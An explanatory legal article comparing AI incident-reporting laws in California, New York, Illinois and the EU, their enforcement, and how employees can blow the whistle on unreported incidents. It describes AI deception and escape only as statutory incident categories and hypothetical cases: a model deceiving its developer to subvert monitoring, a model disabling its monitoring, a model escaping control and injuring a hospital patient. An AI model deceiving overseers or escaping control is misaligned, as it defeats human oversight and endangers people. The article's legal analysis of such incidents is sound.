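# Whistleblowers, public disclosure and the missing private right of action in AI incident law

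## What the incident laws require and who can enforce them

AI incident laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell a public authority when something has gone badly wrong with one of them. California's law has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own version in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence.

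In the three American states, the attorney general, who is the state's chief legal officer, enforces a company's duty to report incidents. This is public enforcement, in which a government body sues or imposes a fine on everyone's behalf. A private right of action would let private persons sue over a breach of the statute that grants it, but none of the three states grants one for an unreported incident. If a developer hides an incident that put people in danger, the attorney general can sue for a penalty, but those people cannot sue under the law that the developer broke.

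The attorney general also has to learn of an incident before acting on it. The company and some of its employees are quite possibly the only ones who know, so the incident may come to light only through a whistleblower. People disagree about whether this is good enough. Some would leave enforcement to public authorities, some would let outsiders sue, and some would rely mainly on employees and publicity. Much of that disagreement depends on details of wording.

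### What a developer must report in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. A summary by the law firm Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describes it as the successor to SB 1047, a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed the year before.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Both must report a "critical safety incident", which can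 be any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, and that in effect are the model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

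The act defines a catastrophic risk as a material, foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, with a frontier model contributing materially to the harm. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available from other sources and from lawful activity of the federal government. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage.

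These categories are narrower than the phrase "critical safety incident" suggests. Stealing a model's weights is not a reportable incident of the first kind if nobody is hurt, even if the thief could use them to cause harm later. If a developer loses control of a model and it destroys $10 million of other people's equipment, the event falls outside the third kind as long as nobody is hurt, and presumably outside the second, because the loss is a hundredth of the threshold.

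Unlike the others, the fourth kind requires no victim. It requires a judgement that the deception showed "materially increased" catastrophic risk, which the developer initially makes from logs and transcripts that outsiders do not have. A company could decide in good faith that the risk had not risen enough, and so not report the event.

### Deadlines, penalties and secrecy under SB 53

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The form covers the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model.

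A developer must report within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Summaries of the act differ on who receives this report. In the text that the California Legislature enacted, it goes to "an authority" appropriate to the nature of the incident, with law enforcement and public safety agencies as the examples. The Office of Emergency Services may well qualify, but the clause does not mention it, and a developer that called the right police force would seem to comply. The safer reading is that this developer must still report to the Office within 15 days, because the 15-day duty covers "any" critical safety incident. Some doubt remains because that duty is "subject to" the 24-hour one.

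Members of the public can use the same reporting mechanism as developers. The Office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public. A member of the public who files a report therefore has no right to a decision on it.

The Office can also designate a federal law or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to or stricter than SB 53's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, even if that standard doesn't require any report to California. Violating the federal standard would still count as a violation of SB 53.

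A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty is recovered in a civil action "brought only by the Attorney General." For the smallest such developer, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty does not accrue daily, so failing to report an incident for months may cost a developer no more than reporting it just after the deadline. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the penalty clause does not cover them.

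A company that went further and publicly denied an incident might also breach the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The same penalty cap and enforcer apply.

Most of what the state receives stays out of public view. Three sets of documents are exempt from the California Public Records Act, under which people can request state records:

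- incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services;
- reports on catastrophic risk from internal use of models, which large developers send to the Office every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- reports from "covered employees", meaning employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

The legislature's stated reason is that such documents could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Office and the Attorney General may share incident and employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies after considering trade secrets and security.

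The act provides annual summaries instead of access to the reports. Beginning on 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised, aggregated report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must send them a similar one on the reports from covered employees. The act does not provide for any public figure before that date, even a count. The Office's summary can cover only incidents that somebody reported.

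### New York and Illinois

New York adopted nearly the same text as California after a longer process. Its governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, then signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *A. 9449*, replaced the original article with one whose definitions of frontier developer, catastrophic risk and critical safety incident match California's almost word for word. The codified law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), has the same ten sections.

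New York differs most from California in when incidents must be reported. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A company in California can argue about the day it "discovered" an incident, but in New York the period can start once the company knows the facts, even if nobody there has yet concluded that an incident occurred. New York's 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's and also doesn't name the "authority".

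The ordinary report goes to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The office can make regulations, including rules that require more information after an incident, and it recovers its costs from the large developers. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a developer $1,000 a day for operating in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The act does not let the office fine a developer for failing to report an incident. Instead, the attorney general has to sue, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, but only from large developers.

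The New York State Legislature addressed private suits more clearly than California did, providing that nothing in the act creates a private right of action "associated with violations of this article". The act has no whistleblower section, so an employee in New York has to look to other law for protection. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, and the first annual summary is due from 1 January 2028, a year later than California's.

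Illinois was the last of the three states to act, with Governor JB Pritzker signing SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported the bill and that it passed the state House unanimously. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives developers 72 hours to report after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The report goes to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, so the enforcer gets a copy from the start, whereas in California and New York the enforcer may learn of an incident only if another agency passes the report on. The Illinois law also makes clear that its 24-hour duty is additional, because it omits the "subject to" wording that leaves this unclear in the other two laws.

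The penalties match New York's, and the attorney general "exclusively" may sue for them. The act disclaims any private right of action over violations. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* quotes Attorney General Kwame Raoul as saying at the signing that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough". He called it a beginning. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6 percent of annual revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less.

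Illinois also requires an annual independent audit of each large developer, starting in 2028. The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which covers published safety frameworks and transparency reports, but not with section 15, which contains the duty to report incidents. An auditor may still find a hidden incident, because a framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents, and the company must comply with its own framework.

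Section 20 protects covered employees who make disclosures to the state agency, the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, much as California's law does. A separate amendment to the state's general Whistleblower Act forbids retaliation against "an employee", not just safety staff, for disclosing or threatening to disclose in good faith any violation of the new AI law. The amendment does not specify who must receive the disclosure, whereas other paragraphs of the same section require it to go to a public body, a government agency or a supervisor. Read literally, it could protect an employee who went to a newspaper, though a court might well read in a limit like those in the other paragraphs. The clause that keeps covered employees' reports out of public records also has a drafting flaw, because it refers to reports under section 30, which has nothing to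 do with employees.

### The European Union

The AI Act has two incident duties. One applies to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", the act's category for the models it treats as most consequential. Article 55, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires them to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities as appropriate. It sets no deadline in days. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has since published a template for these reports and made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing. The three state laws offer developers no comparable assurance.

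The other duty, in Article 73, concerns high-risk AI systems. The act classifies systems as high-risk because of their use or because they are safety components of regulated products. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* summarises the Commission's draft guidance on this duty. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes, the first of which is death or serious harm to a person. The word "indirectly" makes this definition wider than the American ones, and it has no threshold of 50 victims.

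In July 2026 the European Union amended the act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the core high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems classified by their use and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, so Article 73 will have little to apply to before then. Under the amended act, incident reports now go to the AI Office when the same company or group builds both the high-risk system and its underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office then passes the information to the national authority. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) presents this as part of a broader centralisation of enforcement. National authorities still oversee some systems, including those in regulated products and certain systems for law enforcement and the courts.

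For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can enter premises, copy records, question staff and impose fines for breach of any applicable provision. It can also order periodic payments of up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover per day to make a company submit to an investigation or obey a decision. A company with $500 million in yearly turnover could owe roughly $68,000 a day, which would exceed California's maximum penalty after 15 days. These payments punish obstruction, so a failure to report does not trigger them by itself. The Office must publish its decisions on non-compliance, including the company's name and the penalty.

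An outsider in Europe has a right to complain. Under the amended act, the AI Office may, but does not have to, use its powers after a complaint under Article 85, even before it opens a formal investigation. If a national authority asks the Office to act, the Office must reply within four months that it will do so or explain why not. The new enforcement article sets no such deadline for answering a member of the public.

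One possible route to a lawsuit is the EU directive on representative actions, which lets approved bodies sue to protect consumers' collective interests. The AI Act amends that directive, and the amendment has applied since 27 July 2026. It is uncertain whether a failure to file a report with the AI Office harms consumers in the sense the directive requires.

| Law | Deadline | Recipient | Enforcer | Penalty for not reporting | Private suit over the breach |
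|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; "an authority" for the 24-hour report | Attorney General only | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | None granted, none expressly denied |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; "an authority" for the 24-hour report | Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, large developers only | Expressly denied |
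| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; "an authority" for the 24-hour report | Attorney General only | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, large developers only | Expressly denied |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" for systemic-risk models; Article 73 time limits for high-risk systems | AI Office, or national authorities for other high-risk systems | AI Office and national authorities | Administrative fines | Complaint to the authority; possibly an action by a consumer body |

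### Three lawsuits that are easy to confuse

Commentary on these laws often confuses three different lawsuits, which a hypothetical case helps to distinguish. Suppose that a frontier model escapes its developer's control in California and disrupts a hospital's equipment, injuring a patient. The developer works out what happened but files no incident report. An engineer on its safety team tells the Attorney General, and the company fires her.

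Under SB 53, the engineer can sue her employer for retaliation, which means punishing an employee for a protected disclosure, a report for which the law forbids punishment. The court may award her attorney's fees if she wins. It will ask whether she had reasonable cause to believe that she was revealing a violation or a serious danger, and whether she lost her job because of the disclosure. It need not decide whether the company had to report the incident, and her winning would not put a report on file. In Illinois, the same engineer would probably rely on the older Whistleblower Act, because the new AI law's clause against private suits covers the whole law, including its section on whistleblowers.

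The patient can sue too, for the injury. That claim rests on ordinary law, such as negligence, and does not depend on any AI statute. Legal Examiner's *Illinois New AI Law Starts January 2027* says the Illinois act gives people hurt by AI no legal avenue. That is true of the act itself, but all three state laws also contain a clause preserving rights and remedies under existing law. The patient's practical difficulty is finding out that an AI model had anything to do with his injury. Even if the company had filed its report, he could not have obtained it through a records request.

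Only the Attorney General clearly has the right to sue a company for failing to report an incident. The patient, another hospital that runs the same model, or a public-interest group might also want a court to order the company to report or penalise it for not having done so. New York and Illinois expressly rule out such private suits under their acts. Local rules offer no alternative in California or Illinois. California's SB 53 overrides city and county rules from 2025 or later on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

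California's position is a little less settled. SB 53 lets only the Attorney General seek the penalty, but no clause bars private suits in general. The legislature wrote a right to sue into the half of the act that protects employees, so its absence from the reporting half looks deliberate. A plaintiff might try the state's Unfair Competition Law instead. According to *California*, a legal handbook's chapter on that law, it makes violations of other statutes "independently actionable", with equitable remedies such as an order to stop the unlawful practice. A company would answer that the legislature made the Attorney General the only enforcer of this duty. To have standing, the plaintiff would also need an injury and a causal link to the violation that the court will recognise, and someone whom the incident only put at risk may have neither.

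The enforcement gap is widest for the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer and gets around its controls. There may be no injured person to sue, and if the engineers who noticed keep quiet, no one has a retaliation claim either. That leaves only the Attorney General, who has not been told about the incident.

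## How an employee can report an unreported incident today

An employee who learns that her company has not reported an incident can report it to the Attorney General, and California law usually forbids the company from punishing her for doing so. How well the law protects her depends on her job, what she reports and whom she tells. This is general information, not legal advice, and an employee should speak to an employment lawyer before copying any documents.

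California has two tiers of protection. The first covers every employee and is much older than SB 53. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which FindLaw reproduces, bars an employer from retaliating against an employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. Because SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, an accountant or a recruiter at the company can report its failure to do so under this protection. SB 53 expressly preserves that right for employees outside its own protected group.

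The second tier is new and covers far fewer people. SB 53 added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code, which lets covered employees report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this an important extension, because California's general law protects only reports of unlawful conduct.

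Only the second tier of protection is limited to employees in critical safety roles. Other employees, such as an accountant, can still rely on section 1102.5. The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated how lawmakers narrowed the bill, reported that the whole law has this limit. Covered employees must also be protected when they warn of harm before it occurs, since a catastrophic risk is by definition something that may not have happened yet. The newspaper's comparison of SB 53 with other laws wrongly marks such warnings as unprotected.

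### Did the company have to report the event?

An employee who wants to rely on the first tier needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. She therefore has to work out whether her employer is a frontier developer and whether the event is one of the four kinds of critical safety incident. As of 26 January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is probably too short by now. Companies seldom publish how much computing power they use to train their models, but an employee may be able to look it up.

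"Reasonable cause to believe" means roughly that a sensible person with the same information would have thought the same. An employee whose belief was reasonable when she reported keeps her protection even if an investigator later decides that the event did not qualify.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that whistleblowers would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material, which she considers close to impossible. This overstates the legal test, because the statute requires reasonable cause, not proof. But her practical concern is fair for the second tier, because an engineer who sees a model behaving dangerously can't easily estimate whether it might kill more than 50 people. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would seem not to count, and a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents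 might not either. A cyberattack that a human directs the model to carry out falls outside the definition at any scale.

A missed incident report is usually easier to judge, because three of the four kinds of incident involve harm that has already happened. The employee needs to know that someone was injured and that the model, or the theft of its weights, caused the injury.

SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" twice. The Labor Code definition is wider than the one that governs the company's duty to report because it includes a theft of model weights that causes only property loss. A security engineer may well be a covered employee because her job is to prevent such thefts, but her company doesn't have to report one that causes only property loss. To report that theft with protection, she would need to argue that it created a catastrophic risk or broke some other law.

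A company that fails to report an incident may also be breaching its safety framework, which SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow. If the framework requires an investigation within a week and nobody investigates, the employee can report that breach without determining whether the event was a critical safety incident. She can also report a materially false public statement about catastrophic risk.

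### Has the company already reported it?

An employee can't use a public records request to check whether her company has reported an incident, but she can ask the company's lawyers or whoever runs its incident response. SB 53 doesn't require them to answer. Still, the Institute for Law & AI thinks the law gives a company a reason to tell its staff when it has filed a report, since employees who don't know may go to the Attorney General.

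She also needs the date the company discovered the incident, because the ordinary reporting deadline is 15 days later. On day 10 the company may still be within the law, unless the incident posed an imminent danger and the 24-hour rule applied. If she alleges a missed report that early, she has a weaker claim to the first tier. A covered employee who fears a catastrophe does not have to wait for any deadline.

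An employee may report the company and then learn that it filed on time. In *P. ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (2023), a nightclub bartender had complained to the owner about unpaid wages, which the owner already knew about. The California Supreme Court disapproved an earlier ruling that telling people what they already know is not a protected disclosure, so the employee does not lose protection just because an agency already has the company's report. She must still have had reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law, which would be hard to show if its lawyers had emailed her the filing date.

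### Choosing a channel

Several bodies will accept a report, but an employee who tells the wrong one can lose her protection. The table is for employees who work in California, except where it lists another place.

| Channel | Who can use it | Protection against retaliation | What the recipient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's anonymous process (large frontier developers only) | Covered employees, and probably others reporting a breach of law | Yes, with reasonable cause | Monthly updates to the employee; quarterly reports to officers and directors |
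| California Attorney General | Anyone, through a hotline | All employees for breaches of law; covered employees also for catastrophic risk | Reviews the call in confidence and refers it; can sue over a missed report |
| Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | Anyone, through an online portal | All employees, for breaches of law only | May review the report; cannot fine the company |
| Federal agency | Anyone | Same as the Attorney General | Depends on the agency |
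| Member of Congress | Anyone | Unclear | No duty to act |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Anyone with information on a securities violation | Separate federal law | May investigate whether the company misled investors |
| New York's new AI office, from 1 January 2027 | Anyone | Labor Law 740, for people working in New York | May review the report |
| EU AI Office | People who know of a breach through their work | National laws under the EU Whistleblower Directive | May investigate under the AI Act |

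The company's own process is often the quickest way to correct an oversight, because a manager can file a late report the same day. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report through it anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and what it has done. It must also share disclosures and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom the employee accuses. These updates leave a dated record that the company knew of the problem, which could matter if the Attorney General sues.

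An employee who reports an incident anonymously may still be identified. Only a handful of safety staff may have seen the incident, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly bar a company from trying to identify the person who reported it. The act lets an employee use the internal process if she believes in good faith, meaning honestly, that something is wrong, but it protects her from retaliation only if she has reasonable cause, meaning that her belief also makes sense on the facts. If her belief is honest but unreasonable and the company identifies her, she has no retaliation claim under SB 53, even though she used the process properly.

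The act requires the process to be "reasonable" but does not specify who must run it. The company's legal department could run it, and that department's duty is to the company, not the employee. An internal report also alerts whoever decided to hide the incident. Section 1102.5 also protects an employee who prefers to tell her manager openly. A federal appeals court held in *Killgore v. SpecPro* (2022) that the protection applies even if the person she tells is the alleged wrongdoer.

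The Attorney General is the obvious outside recipient for a report about a missed incident report, since only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a model workplace notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office, lists the Attorney General's hotline as 1-800-952-5225. Hotline staff refer calls to the appropriate agency, so it would help to mention SB 53 and the Attorney General's power to enforce it.

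The hotline statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7*, requires officials to keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential during the initial review, but not at later stages. The hotline is therefore somewhat more private than the Institute for Law & AI suggests when it writes that the outside channels carry no requirement of confidentiality.

The company should have reported the incident to Cal OES, so the agency's staff can check whether it did. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal through which an employee can submit a report confidentially. But SB 53 does not list the agency among those to whom a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk. An employee who reports a breach of law to Cal OES can rely on section 1102.5, because Cal OES is a government agency. If she reports a danger that breaks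 no law, she has no clear protection, though she would have had it if she had reported to the Attorney General. An employee who knows of an unreported incident can report it to both Cal OES and the Attorney General.

#### Federal agencies, Congress and the SEC

SB 53 protects covered employees who report to "a federal authority" but does not define the term. The FBI surely qualifies, and would be a sensible choice if a model had broken into someone's computers. Finding an agency with the power to act is harder, because no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk as such, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The federal attorney general is a federal authority, so it hardly matters that Luskin finds it unclear whether "Attorney General" in the act means the federal one or California's.

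Reporting to Congress is riskier, because both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI doubt that an individual member counts as a federal authority. Section 1102.5 does protect an employee who testifies before, or gives information to, a "public body" conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. A congressional committee looking into the incident seems to fit that wording better than an individual senator who receives an unsolicited letter.

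The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell their investors. An unreported AI incident could become part of a securities violation if the company assured investors that no such incident had happened, but it is not a violation in itself. An SEC rule bars anyone, including a private company, from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. Since the US Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, the Dodd-Frank Act has protected only people who have reported to the SEC, so telling a manager is not enough. Luskin notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects reports to members of Congress, but that act concerns fraud and securities violations, mainly at companies with publicly traded securities.

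#### New York

The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has no whistleblower section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* correctly reports that the final version omits whistleblower protections, but AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) lists employee protections among its contents. The confusion probably comes from an earlier draft, which included these protections according to the title of Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*.

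People who work in New York must rely instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is broader than California's law. An employee needs only a reasonable belief that the employer has broken the law or endangered public health or safety, according to *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (Caffera, 2021). The danger need not reach SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk. According to JD Supra, the section also covers independent contractors.

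The main restriction is that a worker generally has to try telling the employer before going to a public body. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* describes exceptions that the amendments created, including for an imminent and serious danger to the public, a reasonable belief that a supervisor would destroy evidence, and a reasonable belief that the supervisor already knows about the problem and will not fix it. The last exception should often apply when managers have decided to hide an incident. A worker who suffers retaliation has two years to sue, according to another JD Supra article.

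New York's reporting duty is not yet in force, so nobody can report a breach of it. But workers there can already report a danger to public health or safety under section 740.

#### The European Union

In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool that lets whistleblowers report suspected breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office. They can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous, even when answering the Office's follow-up questions.

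The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which each member state has to write into its own law, protects whistleblowers against retaliation. The AI Act extends the directive to reports of breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. A person qualifies if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her information was true. She may report to an authority without telling her employer first, and a report to an EU body such as the AI Office counts. The directive covers employees, contractors, subcontractors' staff, shareholders, board members, volunteers and job applicants.

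It also protects some people who go public, which neither California tier does. A person may tell the press in any of these situations:

- she has already reported to an authority, with or without telling her employer first, and has seen no appropriate action within the time allowed, which is three months, or six in justified cases;
- she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage;
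- she has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy evidence or because the authority is colluding with the company.

An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but European national laws are unlikely to protect her if an American employer dismisses her in California. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects reports about breaches of state and federal law, so it probably doesn't cover a report that concerns only the AI Act.

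### What to say and which documents to keep

The Cal OES form covers the incident itself. An employee reporting that her company failed to report an incident should add when the company discovered it and how she knows. It also helps to separate what she saw from what she inferred, because an investigator can check an observation such as "The log shows that the model disabled its monitoring at 14:10."

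Disclosing documents is the step most likely to get her into trouble. Section 1102.5 does not apply to employers' actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets or lawyer-client communications. Logs, transcripts and evaluation results at an AI company may well contain trade secrets, and a legal department memo explaining why it did not file a report is probably privileged.

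SB 53 protects covered employees more than section 1102.5 does. Its whistleblower section has no trade-secret exception, and it forbids developers to enforce any "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that prevents a protected disclosure, whereas section 1102.5 refers only to rules, regulations and policies. A safety engineer therefore seems to have a stronger right than the accountant to describe confidential material to the Attorney General, although neither law expressly allows anyone to take documents home.

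The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a person immunity from trade-secret claims if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures to journalists or breaking into files she had no right to open.

A cautious employee would write down what a document is, who wrote it, its date and where the company stores it, so that an investigator can demand it from the company. She should not delete anything or forward files to a personal account. A lawyer can advise her on whether she may safely keep copies and how to hand them over.

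### What happens after the report

No law requires the Attorney General to sue over the incident, decide by a certain date or tell the employee the outcome. A report of a catastrophic risk may lead to no action if no law has been broken. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law.

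Most of SB 53's whistleblower provisions deal with retaliation. If a developer fires a covered employee after she reports, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the firing. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. That is a much higher standard, so a vague claim of poor performance should not be enough. Other employees benefit from the same rule. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), the California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022) that it governs claims under section 1102.5.

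A covered employee can also ask a court for a temporary order, for example to get her job back while the case continues. She must show reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the law, and the court must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline her for something unrelated.

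If she wins, she can recover her attorney's fees under section 1102.5 and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which goes to her and not to the state. That penalty is a hundredth of the maximum for hiding the incident, and the Institute for Law & AI considers it far too small to deter a company with revenue above $500 million. Her other remedies, which the California Labor Commissioner's Office says include reinstatement, lost wages and restored benefits, would cost the company more.

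Lawyers differ over whether SB 53 itself entitles a whistleblower to damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* tells employers that covered employees may seek damages for any harm suffered. Luskin objects that the act does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and expects litigation over the question. The dispute should matter little to someone who reported a breach of law, because SB 53's remedies are in addition to those in section 1102.5. An employee who reported a lawful but catastrophic risk can rely only on SB 53 or a common-law claim for wrongful dismissal, and may also be unable to claim the $10,000 penalty.

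Luskin points out that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, so an employee who signed one may have to argue her case before a private arbitrator rather than in public court. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would void such agreements. An employee usually has one year from the retaliation to complain to the Labor Commissioner, according to Shouse Law Group's *Labor Code 1102.5*.

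Employers can also retaliate against a whistleblower's relatives, a concern in the Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. The Institute for Law & AI criticises SB 53 for not protecting family members. Section 1102.5 partly fills this gap by forbidding employers to retaliate against an employee for being related to a whistleblower.

### Contractors, evaluators and people who go to the press

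Earlier versions of SB 53 covered more people. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described protections for employees and contractors of large developers. The San Francisco Public Press traced the change to amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, which removed contractors, freelancers and board members and limited the new tier of protection to safety staff. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies had worried about bad publicity and trade secrets. He argued that if too many people were protected, the number who might use the protection unfairly would become very high. However, the newspaper noted that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways do protect contractors.

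Some workers with "contractor" in their job title can still be protected. Section 1102.5 counts some "client employers" as employers, so it may protect an engineer employed by a staffing agency and placed at an AI company. California also presumes that many workers are employees unless the company proves otherwise. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that she is really an employee, an argument that isn't available to a genuine freelancer.

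External evaluators usually work for an organisation other than the developer. Their own employer is arguably barred from punishing them for reporting a developer's breach of law. But the developer can refuse to renew the evaluator's contract or withdraw its access to the models, and SB 53 offers no remedy for that. An evaluator can still use the Cal OES portal, which is open to everyone, and the trade-secret immunity for confidential reports to officials applies to any individual.

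Neither tier of protection in California covers going to the press. *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative's response to an early draft of the bill, urged lawmakers to protect public disclosure if officials mishandled a report, if the matter was very urgent or if someone might destroy evidence. It cited the EU directive as a precedent. The enacted law has no such clause, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that it does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent.

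### An engineer on day 20

In the hospital example, a large frontier developer discovers on 3 November 2026 that one of its models escaped its control and disrupted a hospital's equipment, injuring a patient. The developer shuts the model down that day, which ends the danger, so the 24-hour rule probably does not apply. The 15-day deadline passes on 18 November. On 23 November, 20 days after the discovery, an engineer on the safety team finds the note "no external report" in the incident file.

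She asks the head of incident response, who confirms that the company has told no one. She now has reasonable cause to believe that it missed the deadline. She writes down the relevant dates and the file's location, and speaks to a lawyer on Tuesday. On Wednesday 25 November she calls the Attorney General's hotline and submits a report through the Cal OES portal. Both tiers may protect her call to the Attorney General, and section 1102.5 protects the report to Cal OES.

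The company might argue that it "discovered" the incident only on 12 November, when the hospital confirmed the injury. The deadline would then be 27 November, and the company would not yet have broken the law. She should still be protected, because a log entry from 3 November gave her a reasonable basis for her belief. She could remove the doubt by waiting until 28 November, but the authorities would then learn of the incident later.

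If the company fires her on 4 December, nine days after her report, the timing helps her show that the report contributed to the decision. She can ask a court for a temporary order straight away, and would usually have until about 4 December 2027 to complain to the Labor Commissioner. Section 1102.5 would still have protected her report if she had worked in accounts instead of on the safety team.

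**If nobody was hurt**, the escape is not a reportable loss of control, and the company probably had to report it only if the model had deceived the company in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. As a member of the safety team, the engineer can still tell the Attorney General if she has reasonable cause to think that the escape revealed a catastrophic danger. The accountant cannot safely do the same unless she can identify another breach of law, such as a failure to follow the company's safety framework.

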